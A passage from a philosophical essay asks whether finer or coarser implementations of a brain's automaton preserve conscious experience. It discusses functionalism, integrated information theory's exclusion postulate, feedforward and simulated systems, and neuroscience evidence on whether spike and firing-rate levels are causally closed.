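5. So if a causal structure theory allows that the feedforward network may be conscious, experiments refute it, and if it denies this, no experiment can test it.

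Several people have questioned the premises. Larissa Albantakis, for instance, objected that the argument rules out using first-person experience to validate the reports of healthy adults. I know that my reports of pain are generally accurate because I have the pains, and nothing like that supports the reports of an unrolled network. This is a fair reason to trust human reports more than the network's, but it does not show what the network lacks.

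The networks in premise 2 may also differ from a brain much more than Kanai and Ma's circuit differs from its loop. Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems showing that feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, but these theorems don't guarantee that a feedforward network reproduces the recurrent network's intermediate values. A network that exactly matched a brain's responses to every sequence of inputs would refine the smallest automaton with that behavior, but not necessarily M. Unless behavior is enough for consciousness, which most functionalists deny, the refinement claim doesn't imply that such a network is conscious.

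Doerig and colleagues' two main examples therefore deserve different verdicts. In the first, surgeons replace the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the rest of the brain the same signals. The patient still says the rain sounds like music. As with the chip that replaced an early visual area, the circuits that make judgments are intact, so we have some reason to think the patient still hears the rain. In the second example, the whole brain is feedforward. It produces the same speech, but nothing guarantees that anything in it still judges as the original brain did. They treat the second example as a larger version of the first, and that is the doubtful step in their argument about experience.

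Two systems can behave identically at one time delay and differently at others. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units, each reading the other three, with a chain in which each unit makes a noisy copy of the one before. After two steps, the first recurrent unit is an unreliable copy of its own starting value, because the starting values of the other three units cancel out. The chain's third unit is an equally unreliable copy of the chain's first unit, so both systems relate input to output in exactly the same way at a delay of two steps, though not at one or three. Integrated information theory assigns the recurrent network 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain none. Agreement at one delay does not make either system a refinement of the other, so pairs like this have no bearing on whether refinement preserves experience.

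### Feedforward machines of the same size

Unrolled circuits are usually larger than the loops they replace, so the extra size, or the inefficiency it brings, might explain any difference in experience. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, remove this difference in size. They start from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem in automata theory, by which every finite automaton has a refinement built as a cascade, where signals between components travel in only one direction. For some automata, the cascade needs no more states than the original.

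A simple example has two cells, a and b, that each depend on both: a′ = a AND b, and b′ = a OR b. Integrated information theory assigns this system a positive value of integrated information (Φ) in every state. The same system can be stored as p and b, where p is 1 when a and b differ and 0 otherwise. After any step, a and b differ exactly when they differed before it, so p′ = p. The rule for b becomes b′ = p OR b. The first cell now depends only on itself and the second depends on both, so b has no effect on p. The theory assigns this version zero, although its four states follow one another in the same pattern as before.

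The method works when we can find a series of closed partitions, each splitting the groups of the previous one in half. The three-cell machine has such a series, because its images have one, two, four and eight states. We can therefore keep x and z and replace y with the parity cell p, as in the earlier device that stored p and x. Signals between cells then pass only from p to x to z, which removes the loop between x and y. Each cell still reads itself, so "feed-forward" here describes the connections between cells.

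As plain automata, the looped machine and the cascade refine each other, since their states match one to one. As combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), neither refines the other, because each has cells that depend on two cells of the other. If the plain automaton is sufficient for an experience, both machines must have that experience. Someone who thinks the separate parts matter can hold that the machines differ in experience and still accept that refinement preserves it.

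Hanson and Walker take the first view. They argue that the two machines differ only in the labels attached to their states, and that any measure of consciousness should give the same answer for systems with the same state-transition diagram. But the machines differ in more than labels, since they respond differently when someone flips the x register. Hanson and Walker's criterion also treats the rotary switch and the three separate cells alike, because the switch's eight positions have the same diagram. Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid this result.

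According to integrated information theory, systems that go through the same states in the same order can differ in experience if their units are connected differently. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an example of three systems, each with three binary units, that give an output after every eight inputs of 1. All three step through eight states in the same order, but their units have different connections. The theory assigns the first a rich structure and the second a poorer one with fewer distinctions, and it divides the third into two separate pieces. If the theory is right about these systems, no automaton with unstructured states is sufficient for any experience.

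### "At least" and "exactly" the same experience

So far the question has been whether a finer system loses an experience. It could also gain one. We should therefore separate two claims about a system that implements a refinement of M and is in a state corresponding to the brain's:

- The system has at least the brain's experience, meaning that it includes a subject who feels what the brain's owner feels.
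- The system has exactly the brain's experience, meaning that it includes that subject and no other experience.

If a coarse-grained organization M is sufficient for an experience, a refined system that still has M also has that experience. But in some clear cases the refined system contains other experiences too. If the nation of China had your experience, it would also contain the different experiences of its hundred billion citizens. A pregnant woman may be a more ordinary example, since her fetus may have experiences of its own. Functionalists who say that a refined system has "the same experience" must therefore mean only that it has the experience M is sufficient for, or must specify whose experience they mean.

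Chalmers suggests assigning minds to pairs of a system and an automaton it implements. A computer that ran two sufficiently complex AI programs at once would then have two minds. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering questions in Chinese. His brain supports one mind, and the causal pattern among the marks on paper might support another.

Taken literally, this proposal counts too many minds. A brain that implements M also implements many finer automata, and if M is sufficient for an experience, so are all its refinements. The brain would then have a separate mind for each automaton, all with the same experience. But the two automata in Chalmers's example of two programs are independent, while M and its refinements are not, because the state of a refinement always fixes the state of M. It seems reasonable to count one mind when nested automata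 are sufficient for the same experience, and to count more only when the added organization would be sufficient for an experience by itself.

Doerig and colleagues show how detail that changes a system's consciousness, according to integrated information theory, could be added without affecting its behavior. One can cut a feedforward network between two layers and insert a device to which the theory assigns a very high level of consciousness, followed by another feedforward network that undoes the device's changes to the signal. The rest of the original network then receives the same signal as before. All the original layers remain, so apart from the extra delay, the new network is a refinement of the old one. The theory assigns no consciousness to the old network, but it assigns the new one as much as the device has.

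The same method works for the content of an experience. Suppose the network is in an experiment where each eye sees a different picture, and it reports a cat. Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent network that, according to integrated information theory, has the structure of the experience of smelling ham. The combined system still reports the cat, but the theory implies that it smells ham. They rightly present this as a problem for the theory. It does not show that refinement destroys experience, because according to the theory the original network had no experience.

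If we inserted the ham device into a conscious person's visual system instead, a functionalist who accepts M as sufficient would say that the person still sees a cat, and that any experience of smelling ham belongs to someone else. Kanai and Ma allow that one system may have experience at more than one grain, which leaves room for a related answer. On their view, a simulation could have experience at the coarse grain of the brain it simulates, whether or not it also has experience at the grain of its hardware.

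The added detail might change what the original person feels, so that their experience of the cat now includes a faint smell of ham. In a refinement, the state of M and the input determine the next state of M whatever the added detail is doing. If M determines the person's judgments, those judgments will be the same with or without the device, and the person will never notice or mention the smell. Chalmers found this situation incredible in his dancing qualia argument, and people who doubt that argument will doubt this one equally.

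A more direct reply is that such cases show that M is too coarse, which a critic of simplified brain models would welcome. Suppose that two brains implement M in the same state, but a difference in their ion channels makes a headache worse in one of them. Then M does not determine how bad the headache is, so M was not sufficient for that exact headache. The refinement claim still holds, because it applies only when an automaton is sufficient.

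The claim does fail on views where M produces the experience in an ordinary brain but would not in a system where another level of organization took precedence. Putnam's condition on parts and the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory both have this consequence.

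## Whether one grain excludes the others

A brain that implements M, the automaton with a component for each neuron, also implements M's coarse-grainings and many of its refinements. If several of these automata are sufficient for experience, each might bring a separate experience, or they might share one. One might also exclude the others, so that only it brings an experience. Adding detail to a conscious system could then take its experience away.

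### Systems paired with automata

Chalmers pairs each mind with an automaton that a system implements, so he expects two minds when one computer runs two complex AI programs. That seems unproblematic, because any state of one program can occur with any state of the other, and an engineer can stop either without affecting the other. But with nested automata, nobody could stop M and leave a refinement of M running, so if both are sufficient for the same headache, it seems reasonable to count only one headache.

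Some independent automata seem to belong to one person. Suppose two circuits in a brain have no effect on each other and each is sufficient for the same headache. If we treated them like the two programs, we would count two subjects. Most people would say that one person has one headache and a spare mechanism for it. To agree with them, Chalmers would need an account of what makes two automata belong to one subject.

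### Two computations in the same wires

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir accepts that rocks do not implement complex automata, but argues that one machine could implement two of them with the same parts. He starts with a gate that distinguishes low voltages (under 2.5 volts), middle ones (2.5 to 5) and high ones (over 5). It outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count only high voltages as 1, and OR if we count both middle and high voltages as 1. Chalmers's definition of implementation allows both readings, since under each one the gate gives the correct output for every combination of inputs.

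Another of Shagrir's gates computes AND on both readings. When both inputs are at 3 volts, it maps 0 and 0 to 0 on the stricter reading and 1 and 1 to 1 on the looser one. Shagrir suggests that we could use such gates to build a machine that implements two different automata of the same complexity, or the same automaton twice in different states. If that automaton were enough for a mind, the machine could have one mind that sees a red ball and another that sees a blue one.

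Three voltage levels are too few for this. A wire that counts as 1 on the stricter reading always counts as 1 on the looser one too. Given a middle voltage, an inverter would have to output a high voltage to be right on the stricter reading and a low one to be right on the looser reading. One of Shagrir's own examples, a gate meant to compute XOR and NAND, gives the wrong NAND output when one input is high and the other is in the middle. Four levels are enough because they can represent every combination of two bits, so each wire can carry one bit of each computation and a gate can process the two bits differently.

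Shagrir objects that he has only one mind, whereas Chalmers's account would allow his brain to have several. He adds that the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effects. If a machine's limbs responded to only one of the two bits, a mind that depended on the other bit might think it was raising an arm that was lying still. He also thinks the result threatens the ideas that minds depend on physical states and that computation can provide a foundation for the science of the mind.

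Chalmers is not troubled by systems with two minds, and the four-level machine gives him little reason to be. If two programs in separate parts of a computer's memory have two minds, it is hard to see why packing their bits into the same voltages would remove one. The extra mind would be wrong about its surroundings, like a person whose nerves run to the wrong body, but its states would still cause its own later states. Shagrir also has weaker grounds than it seems for claiming to have only one mind. He knows that he has one stream of experience, but he would know the same thing if there were another subject in his head.

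### How integrated information theory picks a grain

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from features that its proponents think every experience has, and looks for their physical counterparts. One of these features is integration, meaning that an experience is a single whole, so we see left and right together in one experience. Another is exclusion, meaning that an experience has definite limits. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) points out that our visual field includes a left and a right side but does not extend to the back of the head.

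To find the physical counterpart of an experience, we look for the part of a system that has the most power over itself as a whole. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe a procedure that comes down to these steps:

1. Choose a set of units, and hold everything outside it fixed.
2. Put the units into each of their possible states, and record how likely each next state is.
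3. Find the past state and the next state that the units' actual present state specifies most strongly.
4. Divide the set into parts in every possible way, and measure how much of this information is lost when the parts can no longer affect one another. A division may block influence in only one direction. The loss at the weakest division is the system's integrated information, φₛ.
5. Repeat this for every other set of units and every grain. The candidate with the highest φₛ is called a complex, and it excludes every candidate that overlaps with it. Then look for the next complex among the units that remain.
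6. Work out what each group of units within the complex specifies about the complex's past and future, and how these specifications overlap. According to the theory, this structure determines what the experience is like, and a total called Φ measures how much experience there is.

In the three-cell machine, nothing depends on z, so blocking z's influence on x and y loses nothing, and the three cells together have a φₛ of zero. Cells x and y depend on each other, so any division between them loses something, and the pair has a φₛ above zero. The theory therefore leaves z out of the complex. If we inspect the machine only on every second tick, however, the next value of x depends only on x and the input, and likewise for y. The two cells do not affect each other at that grain, so the pair has a φₛ of zero.

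According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), the result depends on three choices of grain: how we divide matter into units, how long a time step is, and which states of a unit we distinguish. A unit might be one neuron that either fires or doesn't, or a population of neurons whose state is the number of spikes in some interval. Under the theory, the right choices are those that maximize integrated information, so they are not up to the scientist.

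The exclusion postulate therefore applies to grains as well as boundaries. Once a set of neurons forms a complex at one grain, the same neurons cannot support another experience at a finer or coarser grain, or as part of a larger or smaller set. Marshall and colleagues justify this by the principle that, among competing entities, only the one that exists most exists, which they call maximal existence. Barrett and colleagues conclude that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment, though most complexes are tiny and have almost no experience.

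The table shows how many minds there would be on each of three views, ignoring tiny complexes. The first two columns of numbers assume that each automaton is sufficient for a mind.

| Case | One mind for each automaton | Nested automata share a mind | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brain-like circuits with no connection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two independent automata in the same wires | 2 | 2 | at most 1 for the same set of wires |
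| A brain that implements M and nine refinements of M | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion people who act as the neurons of one brain | at least 100 billion + 1 | 100 billion + 1 | 100 billion, if each person's brain has a higher φₛ than the nation |

### When a coarser grain wins

Although the finest grain leaves nothing out, a coarser one can give more information about what a system does next, because merging states can remove noise. Consider two cells that stay at 1 if both are 1. From any other state, they move at random to one of the three states in which at least one cell is 0. If we set the cells to each of their four states equally often, their present state gives 0.81 bits of information about the next one. Now group the three states that contain a 0 as "off" and call the remaining state "on". Off always leads to off, and on always leads to on, so if we set the cells to off and on equally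 often, the coarser description gives a full bit.

These figures are for effective information, which doesn't measure whether a system is a single whole. In 2016 Erik Hoel and others found simple systems in which integrated information is also higher at a coarser grain than at the finest grain. In 2018 Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi studied a different way of forming large units, which they called black-boxing. It groups several small units over one or more time steps and tracks only the group's inputs and outputs.

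In a 2024 paper on intrinsic units, Marshall and colleagues require a group of components to be integrated itself before it counts as one large unit. Otherwise, they argue, we would be building something irreducible out of reducible components. Without this requirement, we could group gates from all over a computer into one unit and look for a grouping that gives the computer whatever structure we want.

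### Adding and removing detail under exclusion

Suppose a brain's complex consists of neurons, at the grain M describes, and a person with a radio replaces each neuron. The resulting nation implements a refinement of M, but it overlaps with its citizens' brains. If each citizen's brain has a higher φₛ than the nation, exclusion implies that the nation has no experience. The added detail would then have destroyed the original brain's experience without changing M's transitions.

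Removing detail could restore the experience. If simple relays replace the citizens and send the same signals, nothing inside a relay competes with the network, and the network may again be the complex. Exclusion therefore reverses the usual expectation that keeping more detail is more likely to preserve experience.

Block's traveler is a harder case for the theory. Over a few years of eating and breathing, his body comes to consist of tiny crewed ships. Block judges that he feels pain as before. Under exclusion, whether he does depends on how integrated the crews' brains are. If their φₛ is higher than that of the traveler's brain, he no longer feels anything, although his neurons work normally and he complains of pain as he always did.

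A simpler physical system can also preserve an experience. *Integrated information theory* does not require biological material, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are. If neurons are the winning units, the silicon units must affect one another as the neurons do at that grain, but they need not reproduce the neurons' ion channels. The silicon system must also have no other grain with a higher φₛ.

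### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

The most detailed case against simulation concerns a much smaller system. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares a target system of four binary units, P, Q, R and S, with a simple computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 units and, like ordinary computers, stores its program in memory.

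Four of the computer's registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the state of the target, the system being simulated. Other registers store the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several signals, uses the current state to look up the next one in the table. Buffers hold the result until a clock lets the four registers change. One step of the target takes eight updates of the computer, and the four registers keep their values until the step is complete. This cycle repeats, so the computer goes through the same sequence of states as the target indefinitely.

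Marshall and colleagues report that the four target units form a single complex with a high Φ for a system of that size. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. This holds whatever state the computer is in.

By Chalmers's definition, the computer seems to implement the target's automaton. If we treat the program and clock as background conditions and inspect the computer every eight updates, its registers, which occupy separate regions, go from any of their sixteen joint states to the correct next one. The computer would then be a refinement of the four-unit system with much added machinery. A functionalist who thought the four-unit automaton was sufficient for some tiny experience would have to attribute that experience to the computer too.

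Marshall and colleagues found that analyzing the computer at a coarser grain, with its gates grouped into black boxes, one for each target unit, does not recover the target, for two reasons. The groups of gates that qualify as units do not correspond to the units of the simulation. The computer also has bottlenecks, central components that influence has to pass through, and these prevent it from forming a large complex with a high Φ.

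Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different target, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110, so each cell in a row updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. The new target's causal structure was substantially different, but the computer's complexes remained small and much alike. A system's function can therefore change while its complexes stay nearly the same, and two systems with the same function can have very different complexes. We could enlarge the computer to simulate a target of any size, and Marshall and colleagues argue that it would still break up. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behavior, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the feedforward networks of the unfolding argument, which always have a φₛ of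 zero.

These calculations show what the theory implies, and someone who finds the implication absurd can count it against the theory. They also assume that a gate has no smaller parts. A real gate consists of transistors, which consist of atoms, and the theory requires searching those grains too. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has investigated how to do the full search for a real physical system. The conclusion also applies only to computers with a conventional design. Marshall and colleagues propose testing a model of a neuromorphic computer, whose parts work in parallel as neurons do, and leave open whether it would form one large complex.

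### Shanahan's Twin Tononi

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already denied in *Consciousness* (2015) that a detailed simulation of a human brain would be conscious. They compared it to a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Shanahan attacks their claim with a version of the replacement argument.

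Replacing neurons with chips inside the skull might preserve the brain's causal structure, and integrated information theory could then imply that experience survives. Shanahan therefore imagines moving the computation to an external computer. Tiny robots take over each neuron's connections, send its incoming signals to the computer, and pass the simulated neuron's output to the neurons that remain. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too. By the end, the brain has lost its physical feedback loops and its high Φ, but the person behaves as before.

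Shanahan imagines that this happens to Tononi without his knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends integrated information theory and says he is certain he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He can refuse to believe the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks the twin would choose the last, and that the original Tononi would have to say his twin is mistaken about being conscious.

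In a further version, we switch Tononi's brain to the simulation, torture him, and switch him back. According to the theory, he felt nothing during the torture, though he now remembers it as agony. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with his memory of the torture erased before he is switched back. Someone who really believed the theory should accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

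I would refuse too, but refusing doesn't show much about the theory. Someone 95 percent sure that the simulation felt nothing would still have good reason not to risk torture for $10,000.

Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. Tononi and his twin say the same things about their own experience, through matching chains of cause and effect. Tononi does not check his brain's Φ before saying that he is conscious, and he would say so even if it were low. Defenders of the theory can answer that his integrated brain does cause his words, even though something else could have caused the same words. Tononi and colleagues argue that only a complex genuinely causes its actions. But this does not explain why his words should be better evidence of experience than his twin's. Defenders have to add that Tononi's own evidence is the experience itself, which his twin lacks. That reply is consistent,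 but it gives the rest of us no way to tell from their testimony which of them is right.

Shanahan thinks a modified measure of integrated information might help describe the functional organization that leads us to regard something as conscious. He does not use the argument to defend functionalism as a metaphysical theory.

### Who chooses the units

Kanai and Ma share the theory's aim of finding a structure that belongs to the system itself, but they think its treatment of computers starts from an outside view. A theorist who takes hardware components as the units has already chosen how to divide up the machine. Kanai and Ma say we could in principle also calculate integrated information for mixtures of hardware variables.

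The choice of units can determine whether φₛ is zero. The two-cell machine has a φₛ above zero when its units are x and y, but a φₛ of zero when they are x and the parity p, because p does not depend on x.

A defender of the theory can reply that x and p are the wrong units for a device with registers for x and y, because flipping the x register also flips p. I think this is a good reason to prefer x and y for that device. It also means that Kanai and Ma need to find mixtures of variables in a computer that respond to interventions as the simulated neurons should. If any mixture would do, we would face Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton.

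Kanai and Ma also decline to assume exclusion. They claim that the case against simulated consciousness depends on exclusion, but they don't claim that exclusion is false.

That seems right for a nation of people acting as neurons, where only exclusion rules out the network's experience. But rejecting exclusion is not enough for the 117-unit computer. The computer as a whole has no integrated information at the grain of its gates, and the groupings that would turn it into PQRS do not qualify as units. Even if we allowed experience at every grain, the theory would not attribute PQRS's experience to the computer. A functionalist also has to reject either the requirements on units or the claim that experience depends on integrated information.

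### What could decide about exclusion

Exclusion does solve a problem about counting subjects. Your brain without one neuron, with that neuron's signals treated as inputs, has almost the same organization as the whole, and it would be surprising if it were not sufficient for some experience. There is a part like this for every neuron, so your skull might contain tens of billions of overlapping subjects. None of these parts contains another, so the rule that nested automata share a mind does not merge them. Exclusion leaves only the one with the highest φₛ. A functionalist can reply that so much overlap makes them one subject for any practical purpose, just as we count one mountain even though many slightly different boundaries would fit it. This reply seems reasonable, although it makes the number of minds depend partly on how we choose to count.

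Exclusion makes your experience depend on what surrounds you. If engineers connected two people's brains with more and more fibers, there would at first be two complexes. Once the joined system had a higher φₛ than either brain, there would be only one, and a few extra fibers would have ended both people's experiences. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this dependence on outside matter conflicts with the theory's claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues answer that being intrinsic means only that an experience doesn't depend on any observer's point of view. This removes the contradiction but not the sudden change, which closely resembles the brute discontinuity that Chalmers found incredible in the fading qualia argument.

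Tononi and colleagues think that we can verify exclusion by reflecting on any experience. Barrett and colleagues disagree. They consider it a reasonable assumption, but arguably the only one of the theory's axioms that is not obvious from introspection. I agree that introspection does not settle it. I can tell that my visual field has an edge, but not whether part of my brain also supports a second, smaller experience, because I would not be its subject. The step from "each experience has definite limits" to "overlapping experiences do not exist" needs the principle of maximal existence, which is a claim about what exists in general.

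Reports would not show whether a brain had one experience at the grain of neurons and another at the grain of columns, because both subjects would give the same reports. Exclusion might be easier to test for boundaries than for grains. If surgeons gradually silenced the fibers between a patient's hemispheres, exclusion implies that one experience would suddenly give way to two. A sudden change in the patient's reports would be some evidence for this, but a gradual change would be weak evidence against it, because the theory allows reports to differ from experience.

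Marshall and colleagues also use the theory to predict that the winning units and time steps in the brain will match the finest differences in space and time that we can consciously perceive. If the maximum turned out to lie at a thousandth of a second while experience changed only every tenth of a second, that would count against the theory. Nobody can do this test yet. Existing clinical measures, such as the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, fall in deep sleep and anesthesia as the theory predicts, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these are proxies and that other theories of consciousness arguably fit the results too.

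Calculating φₛ at some grain requires the probability of each next state given the present one. At many grains this is not well defined, because the next state also depends on earlier ones. For example, the next value of cell x in the three-cell machine depends on what x and the input were one tick ago, and x's present value doesn't help predict it. Barrett and colleagues say that typical grains for modeling the brain have this kind of memory, and since the theory requires a maximum over all grains, it currently gives no answer for a brain. Assuming that all past histories are equally likely doesn't always fix this, because the results may not converge as we include more of the past. They suggest that the theory may have to drop past and future states altogether.

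A less drastic change would be to compare only grains without memory, where the present state and the input determine the probability of each next state. The theory would then have a definite set of candidates, although the restriction might exclude the grain that matters. For a brain, the result would depend on which coarser levels, if any, are memoryless in this sense.

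## Whether the brain has a coarser level with its own dynamics

A simplified description of a brain is a coarser image of the brain's automaton only if its states form a closed partition of the brain's states, meaning that the present coarse state and input determine the next coarse state. Because brains are noisy, we can require only that the present state and input determine the probability of each next state, and that knowing finer detail would not change those probabilities.

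Knowing the position of every molecule would slightly improve almost any prediction about a brain, so we have to compare two levels at a time. For example, we can ask whether knowing the states of the ion channels helps predict future spikes once we know all the past ones. If it does, the spike level is not closed relative to the channels.

| Level | What its state lists | What closure would require |
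|---|---|---|
| Molecules and ion channels | how many channels of each type are open in each patch of membrane, and the nearby chemical concentrations | channels of one type in the same patch are interchangeable |
| Neuron compartments | the voltage and calcium in each short stretch of a neuron | conditions are uniform along each stretch, and slower chemistry either stays constant or has its own variable |
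| Spikes | which neurons fire in each millisecond, now and in the recent past | neurons affect one another only through spikes |
| Population firing rates | how many neurons in each group are firing | it makes no difference which members of a group fire |
| Whole regions | the average activity of each region | it makes no difference how activity is spread within a region |

### Channels, compartments and spikes

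Counting open channels instead of tracking each one resembles counting molecules in a gas model that Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) analyze in *Software in the natural world*. The gas fills two connected chambers, and at each step one randomly chosen molecule may switch sides. The number of molecules in each chamber determines the probabilities for the next number, because it doesn't matter which molecule moves. Similarly, channels of one type in a small patch of membrane each open and close at random, with probabilities that depend on their shared voltage, so the number of open channels should be enough to determine the probabilities for the next number.

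It is harder to show that spikes have their own dynamics, because the spikes at one moment do not determine the spikes at the next. Two silent neurons will respond differently to the same input if one is just below its firing threshold and the other is far below it. The recent history of spikes might determine the next ones, since a neuron's voltage depends on the signals it has received.

Beniaguev, Segev and London tested something close to this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They simulated a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex in biophysical detail, then trained artificial networks to predict its output spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. A close match required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the cell's NMDA receptors, which let neighboring synapses on a dendrite reinforce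 one another, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The result is evidence against treating a neuron as a simple adding device, but not against closure at the level of spikes. The artificial network received only the incoming spikes from a window of roughly 150 milliseconds, and it still predicted the cell's output well. So in the simulated cell, recent incoming spikes almost determine the next output spike, though by a complicated rule. Closure requires only that some rule exist at the coarser level, however complicated.

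The simulation included no influences that bypass the synapses, so the study could not reveal any. It also held the properties of receptors and channels fixed, whereas in a living neuron they change with the cell's chemistry.

### Influences that bypass spikes

One such influence is the electric field that currents in active neurons create in the surrounding fluid, which acts back on the neurons' membranes. Anastassiou, Perin, Markram and Koch measured this in slices of rat cortex in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011). The fields changed the voltage of the cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron is usually ten or twenty millivolts from its threshold. Yet the fields could strongly influence when neurons fired, especially if they fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

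Chemical signals also spread beyond single synapses. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) gives several examples. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes, so it can reach neurons that have no connection to the one that released it. Dopamine and noradrenaline act over large areas. The paper also notes that some spikes seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the timing of its spikes may depend on its metabolism as well as its input.

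Each of these effects breaks closure for a description that lists only spikes, but adding a variable might restore it in each case. In the three-cell machine, x and y together are a coarser image, though x alone is not. Similarly, a description that lists both spikes and the concentration of dopamine in each cubic millimeter might be closed. This works only if the added variable's next value depends on nothing outside the description. If dopamine release depends on the stores inside each cell, the description has to include those stores too.

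The electric field has to be handled differently. It depends on the neurons' currents and positions, so a level that included every neuron's membrane currents would already determine it. At that level the field is just another way for neurons to affect one another. How much detail we must add before the level has its own dynamics is an empirical question, and the answer could be a few slow variables or most of the cell's chemistry.

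### How far one extra spike spreads

A description in terms of population firing rates leaves out which neuron fired. Experiments that add spikes to a single neuron show how much that can matter.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch in living rats. They measured how much a tiny extra input raised a neuron's chance of firing. Combining this with the number of cells one neuron contacts, they calculated that one extra spike leads to about 28 additional spikes in the neuron's immediate targets. Separate recordings showed a detectable rise in the firing of the surrounding network after a single spike.

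They calculated that this amplification produces voltage fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts that carry no information about the stimulus. They argued that, to compute reliably, the brain must therefore either rely on firing rates or produce large, fast voltage changes that stand out from the noise. Such changes were very rare in their recordings.

The finding counts both for and against closure. If precise spike times are mostly noise, a level that ignores them loses little that the brain could use. But if one spike changes the number of spikes that follow, then knowing about it would allow a slightly better prediction of the population's rate than knowing the present rate alone. The level would then not be fully closed, even if the extra information were useless to the animal.

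A more recent experiment, reported in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2025), used patterned light to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of six awake mice while a microscope recorded 100 to 300 nearby cells. The light typically added between one and seven spikes, so the experiment tested short bursts more than single spikes. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 percent of the other neurons fired more and fewer than 1 percent fired less. Doubling the added spikes raised the neighbors' count by only about a fifth.

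They also trained classifiers to work out, from the other neurons alone, which of up to ten cells the light had hit. The classifiers were right about 60 percent of the time, and the information disappeared soon after the stimulation ended. So which neuron fires affects what individual neurons around it do next. This doesn't show that population rates are leaky, because the classifiers used the pattern across neighbors, which a total discards. To show that, spikes in two different neurons of the same group would have to lead to different totals afterward.

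There is also reason to doubt that irregular firing is noise everywhere. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they felt for objects with their whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in brief windows, milliseconds long, after a touch. The number of spikes varied less from touch to touch than it would if firing were random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. London and colleagues worked in the same part of the cortex, but their animals were not choosing how to move their whiskers, and uncontrolled input can make neurons look noisier than they are.

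Firing can also look random when it is not. In the computer model of *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons are deterministic, yet their spike trains closely resemble random ones, even when the network is sustaining its own activity. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* points out that single cortical neurons in a dish respond very reliably to direct stimulation, so much of the variability in a living brain must come from the network. Averaging over such neurons may discard information that determines what happens next, even if each neuron looks random by itself.

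### When neurons are interchangeable

Some groups of neurons would have a closed firing rate because their neurons are interchangeable. Suppose that ten identical neurons all connect to one another with the same strength and receive the same input. Swapping any two doesn't change how the network behaves, so the number of neurons firing is enough to predict how many will fire next. The group's 1,024 states can therefore be merged into 11, one for each number of firing neurons from zero to ten.

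Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves a general version. It applies to any set of changes to a system's state, such as swaps of neurons, for which making the same change to the present state and the next one never alters the probability of the transition. If we group the states that these changes turn into one another, the grouping is closed. In the three-cell machine, flipping z in the present state flips z in the next state and changes nothing else, so we can merge each pair of states that differ only in z.

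Real neurons in a cluster are not identical, and their connections differ in strength, so this symmetry is only approximate. Averaging also requires neurons to vary independently, but according to the review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, recordings show them receiving coordinated bursts of input.

Closure does not require identical connections, though. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, neurons are on or off, and the connections store a few patterns. The network's overlap with each stored pattern measures how closely its present activity matches that pattern. Rosas and colleagues show that the input to every neuron depends only on these overlaps. Two states with the same overlaps therefore lead to the same probabilities for the next overlaps, even if different neurons are active. A network of hundreds of neurons that stores five patterns thus has a closed level with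 five variables.

The choice of level still matters a great deal, because most ways of grouping a system's states discard details that affect which group comes next. Rosas trained networks of 20 by 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Levels based on the network's symmetries, such as one that records the letter and ignores its orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of states.

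The five overlaps are patterns spread across the same neurons, so the network implements the overlap level as a plain automaton but not as a CSA with one component for each overlap.

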